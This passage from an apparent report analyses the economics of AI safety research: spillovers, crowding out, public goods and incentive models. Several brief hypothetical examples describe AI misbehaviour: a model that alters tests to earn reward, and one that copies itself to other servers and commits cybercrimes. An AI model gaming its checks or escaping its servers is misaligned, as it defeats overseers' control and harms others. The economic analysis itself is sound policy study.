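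Acemoglu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for pollution, where the best policy combined a tax with a research subsidy. In the model of the five developers, a subsidy alone would be enough, because the developers decide only how much to spend on safety research. If the government paid eleven twelfths of the cost, each developer would spend $400 million. Real developers also decide whether to use a safety method once they have it, and whether to release a risky system at all. A charge for harm can change these decisions, but a research subsidy does not.

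The size of e matters as much as the leakage rate, and it probably differs so much between projects that a single average would hide important differences. If a project benefits only developers, e is 0 and the shortfall factor is 3. If the public gains nine times as much as the developers, the factor is 30. Jaffe and colleagues thought the problem would be worst for rare disasters. They found it difficult to see how a market would supply the technology needed to deal with catastrophic climate change, even if policy put the right price on the expected damage.

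### When a rival's gain is a loss

A company may lose customers when a rival becomes more reliable, which the analysis has so far ignored. Suppose that each developer loses δ dollars for every dollar a rival gains, and that customers gain what the developer loses through lower prices. The loss is then a transfer, so the best level of spending for society stays at $400 million.

With δ at 0.25 and θ at 0.5, one more dollar of research still raises a developer's own K by a dollar. But it also raises K by 50 cents at each of four rivals, and the developer loses a quarter of what each of them gains. These losses add up to half of its own gain. It therefore stops sooner, when

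K = b × (1 − δθ(N − 1))

which is $50 million. Each developer spends only $17 million, and the shortfall factor rises to 24. If nothing leaks, rivalry makes no difference to spending, because a developer's research does not help its rivals.

The table gives spending per developer and usable research in millions of dollars.

| Leakage rate θ | Spending, no rivalry | K, no rivalry | Spending, δ = 0.25 | K, δ = 0.25 |
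|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 100 | 17 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 100 | 6 | 25 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Without rivalry, leakage only removes duplication, and moving from complete secrecy to a leakage rate of 0.5 saves society $333 million. When developers are rivals, leakage reduces what they know, and at this level of rivalry full leakage would stop research altogether. Moving to a rate of 0.5 then saves $417 million in research costs but loses $1.39 billion in benefits, leaving society about $970 million worse off. Leakage breaks even when a developer loses about 8 cents for every dollar that each rival gains, so even fairly mild rivalry can turn it from a saving into a loss.

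A developer might also gain from leakage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that an AI accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 would damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer would then have reason to want its rivals to be safe, and δ would be negative. With δ at −0.25 and θ at 0.5, K rises to $150 million, so leakage increases knowledge. δ is plausibly positive for research that makes a product more reliable and negative for research that prevents industry-wide disasters, but the model cannot show which kind of research is more common.

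### What happens when someone else pays

In the earlier case without rivalry, with θ at 0.5, a government or a philanthropist might spend $60 million on open research that all five developers can use in full. Each developer still stops when K reaches $100 million, but it now gets $60 million of that free and needs only $40 million from its own research and its rivals' leaks. It therefore cuts its spending from $33 million to $13 million. Total private spending falls by $100 million, and K does not change.

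Economists call this crowding out. Private spending falls by more than the grant because all open research reaches every developer, but only half of a developer's own research reaches each of its rivals. $100 million of private research therefore gives the five developers only as much knowledge as $60 million of open research. With the grant, society gets the same knowledge for $40 million less, but the developers keep the savings and safety does not improve.

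Suppose instead that everything leaks, and that the government raises the $60 million by taxing each developer $12 million. Each developer then cuts its own research spending by exactly $12 million, from $20 million to $8 million, so neither its total costs nor its knowledge changes. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996) explain in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?* that Peter Warr proved a general version of this in 1982. He showed that if a government taxes the people who voluntarily pay for a public good and spends the money on that good, they reduce their own contributions dollar for dollar.

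Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, worked out when a government changes total giving by moving money between contributors. A small transfer has no effect on the total, because those who receive money give more and those who lose it give less, by exactly the same amount. A larger transfer does have an effect, because some contributors stop giving and then cannot cut their contributions any further to offset it.

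In the model, the developers stop spending altogether when the open grant reaches $100 million, and each grant dollar beyond that adds a full dollar to K. A grant of $60 million leaves K unchanged and only saves the developers money, but a grant of $150 million raises K by half. The fact that a small grant doesn't raise K therefore doesn't show that a large one wouldn't.

The model assumes that a developer's gain from research does not depend on how much money it has, so it does not matter whether developers or ordinary taxpayers fund the grant. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* show that crowding out is complete under this assumption. Without it, contributors made richer by a grant from outsiders may spend some of the savings on more of the public good.

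The model also assumes that developers are identical, so it doesn't show how unequally free-riding can divide the cost. Suppose that one developer has a b of $120 million and the others still have $100 million. The first developer has only 20% more to gain, but at θ = 0.5 it spends $67 million while each of the others spends $27 million. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review a related result by James Andreoni, in which only the richest contributor gives anything when there are many possible contributors.

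Crowding out may be weaker in practice for several reasons. The University of Pisa's *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) mentions warm glow, the value people place on giving itself, beyond what the gift pays for. A company might similarly do safety research to attract staff or improve its reputation, and an outside grant would not give it those benefits. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors do not know how much others value the public good, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

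Perhaps more importantly, the model treats all research spending as interchangeable. If a grant pays for work that no developer would have done, such as a study of a risk that falls entirely on the public, it has no private spending to replace. The danger of crowding out is greatest when funders support projects that companies already have reason to pay for.

Unlike a grant, a subsidy makes each developer's own research cheaper. If the government pays half the cost, developers keep spending until K reaches $200 million, and the subsidy costs $167 million. The same sum spent on open research would end all private research and leave K at only $167 million. Above about $250 million of public money, though, open research does better, because every developer can use all of it. This assumes that outsiders do the research as well as developers do.

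Whether a subsidy increases the supply of a public good can depend on how the government taxes contributors to fund it. In one of three models that Andreoni and Bergstrom compared, each contributor paid a fixed share of the total subsidy bill, and a subsidy always increased the supply. In another, the government charged each contributor a fixed tax, used the revenue to pay the subsidies, and spent the rest on the public good itself. Contributors could then undo the policy by giving less, as long as nobody's tax was higher than what they would have given anyway. Andreoni and Bergstrom concluded that a government that wants to raise the total supply can find a way to do so.

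### Deciding on research together

If the five developers decided together how much to spend on research, they would count what each learned from the others. Without rivalry and with θ at 0.5, each would spend $100 million, the same as under complete secrecy, but would know three times as much (K would be $300 million).

Rivalry can undo this. At δ = 0.25, each dollar one developer gains costs the other four a total of one dollar, so the group gains nothing from research and would agree to do none, even though the public would benefit. At δ = 0.1, the five would agree to spend $60 million each. That is more than the $27 million each would spend separately when half of each result leaks, but less than the $100 million each would spend separately if nothing leaked.

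The model assumes a value for δ. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, instead derived the effects of rivalry from how firms compete for customers. They imagined two firms that make the same product. Each firm first chooses how much research to do, then how much to produce. If one firm's research cuts its cost per unit by a dollar, the other firm's falls by β dollars, so β plays the same part as θ.

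A firm's research helps its rival by lowering the rival's costs, but it also harms the rival because the firm that did the research expands its output and drives down the price. In this model, the rival's output changes in proportion to 2β − 1. When β is above one half, research helps the rival, and firms that decide together do more of it than firms that decide separately. The reverse is true when β is below one half.

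To illustrate the size of the difference, suppose the product costs $100 to make and its price starts at $200 and falls by $1 for every thousand units sold. Research that cuts a firm's own unit cost by x dollars costs 2x² thousand dollars. With β at 0.8, each firm cuts its cost by $7.60 if the two decide separately and by $12.20 if they decide together. With β at 0.2, the cuts are $11.40 separately and $7.20 together. Both arrangements produce too little research, since the best cut for society is $37.80 when β is 0.8 and $18.30 when it is 0.2.

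D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also considered firms that act as a single monopoly in both research and sales. When β is above one half, these firms do even more research than firms that cooperate only on research, because they keep more of the gain, but they sell less. In a correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) reversed part of their ranking for small spillovers. When β is 0.4 or less, firms that compete in both research and sales come closest to the best level of research.

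The correction also discusses what determines β. Early, general research leaks more than work on a specific product, so there is a stronger case for doing it jointly. Cooperation can also raise β, because firms that share a laboratory may share everything they find. A consortium like Europe's ESPRIT computing programme may therefore change both how much research its members do and how much of it each can use. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin warned that their model leaves out many important features of research. The model also leaves out harm to the public.

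### Learning from rivals takes research

The models above assume that leaked knowledge is useful to whoever receives it. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research partly so that they can learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. A company with no specialists may be unable to understand a rival's paper, let alone apply it. Cohen and Levinthal called this ability to learn from others absorptive capacity, and showed that leakage can encourage research because the more knowledge leaks from others, the more a firm gains from being able to learn from it.

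Suppose there is no rivalry among the five developers, and the share of leaked research that each can use rises steadily from zero, if it spends nothing on research, to 100% at spending of $200 million. A developer that spends $100 million can then use half of what leaks. Doubling its spending now doubles its K, because it does twice as much research and absorbs twice as much from the others. Each developer therefore spends $100 million, even at θ = 0.5, and K is $200 million. Leakage no longer reduces spending, and it doubles what each developer knows.

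Crowding out also disappears. With the same $60 million open grant, each developer still spends $100 million, because it needs its own researchers to use the results. Each developer absorbs half of the open research, so K rises from $200 million to $230 million.

Leakage discourages spending on research, but it also gives a company a reason to do research of its own, so that it can absorb what others discover. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* found evidence from American companies that this incentive may sometimes be strong enough to outweigh the discouraging effect. Spillovers had a positive effect in two groups of industries, though Cohen and Levinthal said that this was not a direct test of their model. The effect should also depend on the kind of result. A developer might need its own interpretability team to use a rival's interpretability paper, but hardly any research of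 its own to run a finished safety test that someone else has published.

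## Whether safety research is a public good

The models so far measure safety research in dollars and assume that every dollar buys the same kind of knowledge. But research produces papers, software, data and internal reports, and a company can withhold some of these much more easily than others. The argument's first two premises were that safety knowledge is non-rival and that its producer cannot exclude others from enough of it. Both may hold for some kinds of output and fail for others, and six invented examples help to show which.

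### Six kinds of output

Suppose a university team finds a pattern of numbers inside language models that tends to appear when a model is making something up, and publishes a paper about it. Any number of developers can read the paper and look for the pattern in their own models. The team could have kept the finding to itself, but once the paper is published it cannot stop anyone from learning it. A patent might restrict some commercial uses, as with statins, while leaving others free to build on the idea. Blomquist and colleagues expect such restrictions on interpretability results to be temporary, in a field where researchers have usually posted their papers and code openly. They also point out that computing power, research funding and specialised staff are both rival and excludable, so using the findings of a free paper may still be expensive.

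An open evaluation tool is similar, except that heavy use can spoil it for everybody. Suppose a government institute releases 500 problems that test whether a model can break into computer systems, along with software to mark the answers. One developer can download them without leaving less for others. But if people post the problems and solutions online, they may end up in the training data of later models, which will then score well by reproducing the answers. The institute can prevent this by keeping some problems private and running the test itself. This makes the tool more excludable, because developers have to ask the institute to test their models, and more rival, because its staff can test only a limited number at once.

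The third example is a misuse filter that a developer keeps in-house, a small model that reads users' requests and blocks those seeking help with biological weapons. The filter is non-rival because a competitor could run a copy without reducing the developer's use of it. The developer can keep competitors from using it for as long as the model stays secret, although they can learn something about it by sending requests and seeing which ones it blocks. The developer cannot exclude the public from the benefit of fewer successful attacks.

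Developers also learn from failures. Suppose a company rewards a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests, and the model learns to alter the tests instead. Engineers spend two months finding out why and write an internal report. Any other developer could use the report to avoid the same mistake. The company can withhold it indefinitely, but a rival may still learn the cause by hiring one of the engineers, or by making the same mistake and investigating it.

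The company gains little by withholding the report, apart from the chance that a rival will also waste two months. Selling it would be hard, as Arrow said of information in general, and publishing it might embarrass the company. So the company can exclude others from the report but can collect almost none of what it would be worth to them.

Some safety data is useful mainly for one model. A developer might pay testers to attack its chatbot, collect 50,000 conversations in which the chatbot misbehaved, and use them to correct it. A second developer could train on the same conversations, but its own model probably misbehaves in response to different requests, so it would gain much less. Most of the benefit goes to the first developer and its customers, and it ends when the developer retires the model. If the model is open-weight, the data benefits everyone who runs it.

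The last example is a monitor that reads the numbers inside a model as it works and raises an alarm when they resemble patterns recorded during past misbehaviour. Running the monitor requires the model's weights, so even if the developer published it in full, nobody else could use it until the developer released the weights or someone stole them. The general idea is easier to copy, because a rival that reads about it can build a monitor for its own model if it collects its own records of misbehaviour.

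| Output | Rival? | Whom the producer can exclude | For how long | Who gains | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published interpretability finding | No | Nobody, but using it takes skilled staff and access to a model's internals | Only until publication | Researchers, all developers, and the public if developers apply it | Public good |
| Open evaluation tool | Not until the answers get into training data | Nobody from the published problems, anyone from the private ones | While some problems stay private | Developers, governments, customers | Public good that wears out |
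| Misuse filter kept in-house | No | Rival developers, but not the public | While the filter stays secret | The developer and the public | Club good that lowers risk for everyone |
| Unpublished account of a training failure | No | Everyone outside the company | Until staff take the knowledge elsewhere or a rival repeats the mistake | The developer, and other developers if it shares the account | Club good that is very hard to sell |
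| Safety data tied to one model | No | Everyone outside the company, though few would want it | While the model is in use | The developer and its customers | Club good with almost no outside users |
| Method that needs the developer's own weights | No | Everyone without the weights | Until the weights get out | The developer, its customers and the public | Club good, based on an idea that others can copy |

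### Non-rival and partly excludable

All six outputs are non-rival, apart from the wear on the evaluation tool. But the producer can keep others from using four of them, at least for a while. It cannot exclude anyone from the other two, but only because it chose to publish them. Romer wrote that excludability depends on technology and law. For safety research, it also depends on what the producer decides to do with a result.

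Safety research as a whole is therefore not a public good in the strict sense. All six cases fit Romer's category of non-rival, partly excludable knowledge. Results vary widely in how excludable they are, from a published paper to a monitor that is useless without secret weights.

Being able to exclude others does not make the market work, because a producer may still be unable to charge them. The company with the report on its training failure can withhold the report but cannot sell it. The premise about exclusion would be more accurate if it stated that the producer of safety knowledge cannot capture enough of its value, either because others use it free or because the producer cannot sell it to them. The loss is too little research when results spread freely, and unused or duplicated research when they do not.

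Perfect excludability would not be enough to prevent underprovision either. In the earlier example of a method that costs $30 million and is worth a total of $20 million to the five developers, even a company that could charge every rival the full value would lose money. The benefit to the public is enough to cause underprovision, with or without knowledge spillovers.

### Safety as a "global public good"

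Much of the policy debate uses the broader term "global public good", meaning a public good whose benefits reach people everywhere. The fullest discussion of whether the term fits AI safety is a March 2025 paper by Blomquist and colleagues. The sixteen researchers come from universities and policy institutes in countries including Britain, China and the United States. They present their conclusions as a research agenda and recommend no particular policy.

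The paper describes three layers rather than a single public good comparable to clean air in environmental policy. The technical layer is the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, along with the open tests and protocols that support it. People can share these tools widely without using them up, but unlike clean air, the tools must be built and maintained. Some also help make AI systems more capable, so a government competing with another may want to keep them private.

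The knowledge layer consists of scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it. Blomquist and colleagues are unsure whether this knowledge is itself a public good or a means of providing one, as medical knowledge is for public health. The knowledge becomes more valuable as more people contribute to it, but the expertise needed to apply it is concentrated in a few institutions and regions.

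The institutional layer includes rules, good practice and plans for responding to accidents. One country can adapt another's accident plan without making the original less useful. But a specialist who carries out such plans for one government cannot also work full time for another.

The paper concedes that, for all three layers, a good system of AI safety might benefit everyone in the world while the tools that produce it, such as the in-house misuse filter, are excludable or rival.

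Elsewhere the paper is less careful about this difference. It argues that AI safety is non-excludable mainly because AI and its risks are global, so protective measures help people outside the country or company that took them. This is a good reason to think that nobody can be shut out of lower risk, but not that rivals can obtain the method. The paper's evidence that they can is its observation that researchers post papers and code openly, which they have usually done but could stop doing.

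Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling AI safety a global public good could do harm. Many people now hold the leading developers and their home governments responsible for safety, and the label might dilute that responsibility by suggesting that it belongs to everybody. They report a related criticism of climate agreements, that they can impose the same duties on countries that did little to cause the problem.

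The danger seems politically real, but it doesn't follow from the economics. A stable climate is a standard example of a public good, and economists who call it one commonly want polluters to pay for their emissions. The paper itself suggests that responsibility stays clearer when countries act first. Nuclear safety, for instance, developed mainly through national regulation, and the Three Mile Island accident led to improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards.

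The paper also warns that companies may do less safety research if governments and the public expect them to share every advance in safety while paying for it themselves. It offers no measurements to support this. In the basic model of five developers, more leakage reduced spending whether or not the developers were rivals, but it reduced what they knew only when they were rivals. So the warning applies mainly to research that gives a company an advantage over its competitors. It hardly applies to the report on the training failure, which earns its owner little if kept secret.

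### What the international statements call a public good

Two statements that scientists issued in September 2024 show how loosely people use the term "public good". One came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computer science, attended its Venice meeting, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement from the research organisation FAR.AI.

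IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls AI safety a global public good on the grounds that losing control of advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. It does not argue that safety is non-rival or non-excludable. The good it describes is the world's safety from AI, and its reasoning is sound for that good because a lower risk of global catastrophe benefits everyone. It does not show that the research needed to lower the risk is also a public good.

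The statement does, however, ask for one kind of research that works only if people share it. IDAIS wants methods that a government could use to check what AI developers, and perhaps other governments, say about the safety of their systems. A company might profit from a secret misuse filter, but if one country kept its verification method secret, the results would convince nobody else, because other countries would want to examine the method and try to defeat it before relying on it. The statement therefore calls for international teams to develop and test these methods, with money from many governments and philanthropists.

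*The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed two weeks later, after a meeting at the United Nations. It has 21 signatories, according to Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Its third point, "Fostering AI as a global public good", is about building AI systems that benefit humanity, such as by improving health and education. The public good here is AI itself. Calling AI a public good must be an aim rather than a description, since companies charge for access to most of the leading models and can refuse it.

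Blomquist and colleagues instead read the declaration as treating scientific knowledge as the main public good. This reading fits the declaration's title and its fifth point, which commits the signatories to open science, though neither uses the term "public good". They also discuss a report by a United Nations advisory body, which describes pooling scientific knowledge as a joint investment in a global public good, and a Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024, which applies the idea to the ability to govern AI.

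The four documents therefore apply the label to a safer world, AI systems, scientific knowledge and good government. Bengio helped convene the Venice meeting and co-sponsored the Manhattan Declaration, so the differences probably come more from loose wording than from disagreement. In such statements, "global public good" seems to mean something that matters to everyone and countries should support together. That may be a reasonable political message, but it is weak evidence for the economic claim that developers will spend too little on research.

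### Exploratory research and refinement

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout applies the economic claim only to exploratory research. Trout starts from the general finding that intangible assets, such as algorithms, spill over to other firms more often than other assets do. Exploratory research has especially large spillovers and a high fixed cost, which a company pays once, before it knows how much it will sell. Governments usually justify research grants on these two grounds.

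A high fixed cost can discourage research even if other companies can't learn the results. Suppose a safety method costs $10 million to find and saves a developer 20 cents per customer by preventing accidents. A single company with 100 million customers would save $20 million, so it would pay for the research. If five companies had 20 million customers each, the method would save each of them only $4 million, and none would pay for it alone.

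By contrast, all five companies would work on a small refinement that costs $1 million and saves 10 cents per customer, because each would save $2 million. They would duplicate the work, spending $5 million in total to learn something that one of them could have found for $1 million, but they would all learn it.

Trout considers it unclear how much exploratory safety research the world will need and how much refinement of existing methods. He counts the later versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback as refinements, but many experts doubt that refinements will be enough for more powerful systems. Some want to design AI in a completely different way, for example so that engineers could prove mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits. Such designs would require scientific breakthroughs. Trout proposes compulsory insurance as one remedy and works for a company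 that insures AI risks, though he says the company did not fund the article.

The argument about fixed costs is convincing, but the one about spillovers needs a qualification. Trout implies that refinements spread less than exploratory results do. However, Anthropic and OpenAI published papers on two of the refinements he cites, so any rival can read about them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and in OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers.

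The six test cases suggest that spillovers depend on whether a company publishes a result and whether the result is useful for other models. Routine work produced both the data tied to one model, which hardly benefits other developers, and the internal report on a training failure, which could save every other developer two months if it were shared. The funding shortfall is probably largest in exploratory research, because few companies can recover its high fixed cost. Companies may also share too few of their routine findings.

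### Sum, best shot and weakest link

Knowing that a good is public does not settle how many people have to pay for it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the total supply of a public good is simply the sum of what everyone contributes, and the five-developer model counts research in a similar way. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, the supply equals the largest single contribution. Under the weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest. If x₁ to x₅ are the contributions of five developers and G is the resulting supply, the three rules are:

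- Sum: G = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅
- Best shot: G = the largest of x₁ to x₅
- Weakest link: G = the smallest of x₁ to x₅

A sea wall around an island is a weakest-link good if each landowner builds one stretch of it, because the water comes in at the lowest point. A system for deflecting asteroids is a best-shot good, because only one system has to work.

Suppose the five developers contribute $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million. The table shows what happens if a philanthropist then separately contributes $60 million, or instead gives $10 million to the developer that contributed least, which spends it on the good.

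| Rule | Supply at first ($ million) | With a separate contribution of $60 million | With $10 million for the lowest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 150 | 210 | 160 |
| Best shot | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Weakest link | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applies the same distinction to countries. One country or a small group can supply a best-shot good. A weakest-link good depends on the countries that contribute least, and a sum-rule good depends on the combined efforts of all countries.

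Safety knowledge is often a best-shot good, because once one team has found a method that works, nobody needs to find it again. One possible example, from Blomquist and colleagues, is advances in formal verification, which means proving that a system has certain properties. It can still make sense for several teams to try, because any one of them may fail. If each team has an independent 20% chance of success, five teams have a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. The second team raises the chance by 16 percentage points and the fifth by only 8. Other safety knowledge follows the sum rule more closely. When many people test a model for flaws, for instance, each may find flaws that the others missed.

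A safety method protects people only once developers use it, and that protection often follows the weakest-link rule, since an attacker can go to whichever developer has no misuse filter. This is clearest when that developer's model is as capable as the others and open to everyone. If its model is weaker or harder to access, the other developers' filters still help. Blomquist and colleagues compare the problem to infectious disease, which can begin in one country and spread to others, and suggest that every country where companies develop or deploy AI needs basic safety monitoring.

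Accidents come closer to following the sum rule. Suppose that each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident each year, or one accident every 20 years on average among them. If four of them halve their risk, the average falls to one every 33 years, even if the fifth changes nothing. So a company's precautions against accidents can be worth a lot even when its rivals take none, while its precautions against misuse may then be worth very little.

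The rule also affects how tempting it is to free-ride. Suppose that two developers decide in turn whether to spend $6 million on a safety project that would be worth $10 million to each. If the project is a best-shot good, the first developer can decline, knowing that the second will still gain by paying. If it is a weakest-link good, both must pay for either to benefit. The second developer will therefore pay if the first has, which gives the first good reason to pay. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) predicted that free-riding would be greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link goods. Experiments in which people contributed one after another strongly supported this prediction.

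That finding is only partly reassuring for AI safety. In the weakest-link case, if the second developer valued the project at $4 million instead of $10 million, it would refuse to pay $6 million, and the first developer would have no reason to pay either. Developers may well differ this much, since some are more exposed than others to lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. Much of the benefit also goes to the public, and no developer counts that share. Free-riding on a best-shot good can be harmless, because the project needs only one developer's $6 million.

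A single generous funder may be able to supply a safety method but not ensure that every developer uses it. Suppose a philanthropist pays $10 million to develop a filter and publishes it, and running it costs each developer $2 million a year. Four developers install it, but a fifth decides it isn't worth the money. Spending another $10 million on research into better filters would not change that decision unless the research made the filter cheaper to run. A $2 million subsidy for the fifth developer or a law requiring the filter might change it.

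### Who would pay alone

Olson's idea of a privileged group fits best-shot goods well, because one member with enough at stake can pay for the whole good. Blomquist and colleagues suggest a great power for this role. It might set and enforce standards that mainly serve its own interests and preserve its lead in technology. Other countries would benefit too, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately might intensify the race between them, which would offset some of the benefit.

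A privileged group supplies some of the good, but not necessarily enough. Suppose that a safety method costs $10 million and is worth $50 million to one government, which pays for it. A more thorough version would cost another $30 million and be worth another $20 million to that government and $60 million to other countries. The government stops at the basic version, even though the improvement would be worth $80 million to the world as a whole. It may also choose research that suits the models its own companies make.

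A small group can still fund a public good even if no single member would pay for it alone. Trout gives the example of American car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that develops safer technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. A few large insurers can reach an agreement that hundreds of millions of drivers could not. But Trout acknowledges that insurers seldom cooperate this way.

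A member that values a weakest-link good highly cannot secure it alone. A government that would gain $50 million if every developer used a misuse filter cannot get that benefit by installing the filter only at home. It has to pay or pressure the remaining developers to install it. IDAIS proposes that countries could apply pressure by making access to their markets depend on meeting global safety standards. This would work only on developers that want to sell there.

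## Safety that developers have private reasons to fund

The argument's third premise, that much of the benefit of safety research goes to people who do not pay for it, looks wrong for a good deal of that research. Companies that buy an AI system want it to follow instructions, get facts right and leave unrelated files alone. A system that fails at these things is both unsafe and defective, and a developer that fixes it can expect to sell more.

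Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year from an AI agent that handles insurance claims. Each year, customers who account for 5% of this revenue leave because of the agent's mistakes. Research that halved these losses would keep $50 million of revenue in the first year alone, so the developer would fund it without a grant or legal requirement. Rivals may use part of the result for free, but the developer's own gain is enough to pay for the work.

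*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote at OpenAI in 2019, is an early statement of this reasoning for AI. If buyers know how safe a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. A dangerous product also exposes the seller to reputational damage, lawsuits and stricter regulation. In a perfect market with fully informed buyers and sellers, companies would invest the right amount in product safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought that AI companies had all these incentives, but more weakly than companies in most other industries.

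### One provider and many competing firms

Tsoy models how strong such incentives are when one company provides a language model and several competing firms use it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot answers customers' questions. The chatbot saves them money, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages an agency's reputation or leads to a fine. In the main version of the model, only the agencies bear these losses.

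Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect, and trains its model on it.
2. The provider bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Everyone maximises profit at each step, given what has already happened. The provider collects safety data only because it earns a higher fee at the second step for a safer model.

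Safety data could be people's ratings of the model's answers, or records of attempts to make it misbehave. Accident costs fall as a power of the amount of data, a pattern that researchers have often found when they train models on more data:

cost per unit of output = a + b / K^β, where K = k + n^ρ

Here n is the provider's data and k is the firm's own. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data. The term a is all the costs that more data cannot remove, b is the accident costs that more data can reduce, and β is how quickly those accident costs fall.

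A firm wants its total, K, to reach

(βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of its own data and A is how strongly its profit depends on its costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten agencies, β is 1, bA is $100 million, and a batch of an agency's own data costs $10,000. Each agency then wants 100 batches. If the provider's data is already worth 25 of these, the agency collects the other 75. If it is worth 50, the agency collects only 50. Extra data from the provider therefore crowds out the agencies' data, as open research did in the model of five developers. It makes the chatbots safer only once it is worth more than 100 batches by itself.

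### Who invests too much and who too little

The agencies invest more than would maximise the combined profits of the provider and all the agencies. If their services are fairly similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), combined profits would be highest with 50 batches per agency rather than 100. The agencies invest more because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others, an effect called business stealing. In the model, the same happens with any two or more firms whose products compete at all.

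Tsoy also compares the firms' choice with the level that maximises market welfare, defined as industry profits plus what consumers gain from their purchases. Firms aim higher than this level only if

γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2

where m is the number of firms and γ is how similar their products are. With γ at 0.5, there must be at least eight firms. With only two, it cannot happen. For the ten agencies, the best level is 97 batches, so 100 is slightly too many.

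Market welfare leaves out any harm from accidents that customers bear themselves, but Tsoy adds it in an appendix. If accidents cost customers an uncompensated $3 for every dollar they cost the agencies, and more data reduces both costs in proportion, the best level rises from 97 batches to 184. The agencies' 100 is then far too few. The finding that competing firms invest generously therefore depends on those firms bearing most of the harm. Counting customers' harm does not always raise the best level, though, because lower costs also lead firms to use the model more, and some accidents will happen however much data they collect.

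Each batch of the provider's data helps all ten agencies, but the provider earns only part of what they save. Suppose each batch costs $1,000, ρ is 0.5, and bargaining gives the provider half of each agency's gain. If it charges a flat subscription, it collects 625 batches, which are worth 25 to each agency. The industry would be better off if the provider collected 2,500, worth 50 to each. If the provider instead charged for each piece of text the model processes, it would collect only about 410, because such fees discourage use and leave it with a smaller share of the gain.

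In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but does not make the chatbots less safe. The agencies make up the difference with their own, more expensive data, so the industry spends $8.1 million on data instead of $7.5 million. The agencies would pay the provider to collect more, but it collects the data before they agree on fees, and each agency then bargains only for itself.

Underinvestment by the provider can reduce safety when its model is already so safe that the agencies add nothing. In that case, the provider invests less because it receives only part of the gain, but competition among the agencies leads it to invest more because each will pay more for an advantage over the others. The provider may invest too little or too much, depending on which effect is larger.

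### What minimum standards do

A minimum standard for the agencies has no effect unless it is stricter than what they would choose anyway. A standard of 120 batches would make each agency buy 20 more, at a total cost of $2 million. Having fewer accidents would recover only about $0.4 million of that, so industry profits would fall by about $1.6 million. If the standard were much stricter, the agencies might stop using the model.

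A moderate standard for the provider can have the opposite effect. If the provider had to collect 2,500 batches, industry profits would rise by about $0.6 million. The agencies would gain twice as much as the provider lost, but the chatbots would be no safer. A standard strict enough to raise safety this way would cost far more, and the provider might leave the market.

In Tsoy's model, neither kind of standard lowers safety, although weak regulation could lower it in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model treating costs more simply and leaving out competition and bargaining among several firms.

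These results are theoretical, and no one has yet tested them against what real companies spend. They also concern safe products more than safety knowledge. The modeled firms buy data and training, and each firm's data helps only that firm.

Tsoy also restricts the model to small, frequent errors and excludes catastrophes, which the equations could not easily include. In the equations, accidents rise in proportion to use, and a developer can make them rarer by collecting more examples. But a disaster that has never happened provides no examples, and one that begins while a company is testing an AI model does not depend on sales.

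### False answers and rare disasters

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* divides accidents by how large and frequent they are and by whether they hurt customers or other people. The examples below are Trout's.

| | Small and frequent | Rare, with losses above $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers are hurt** | Someone follows a chatbot's bad advice and suffers a minor harm | A coding agent introduces a bug into a widely used platform, and systems shut down |
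| **Others are hurt** | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted text | A model copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes |

Competition works best on the accidents in the top left. Trout expects developers to put considerable effort into stopping false answers, because unreliable models are hard to sell to banks and other customers for whom mistakes are expensive. These accidents also stay small because customers do not yet trust the models with their most important work. But even here, if progress on false answers stalls, Trout thinks developers will probably go back to making their models larger, where extra spending brings more reliable returns.

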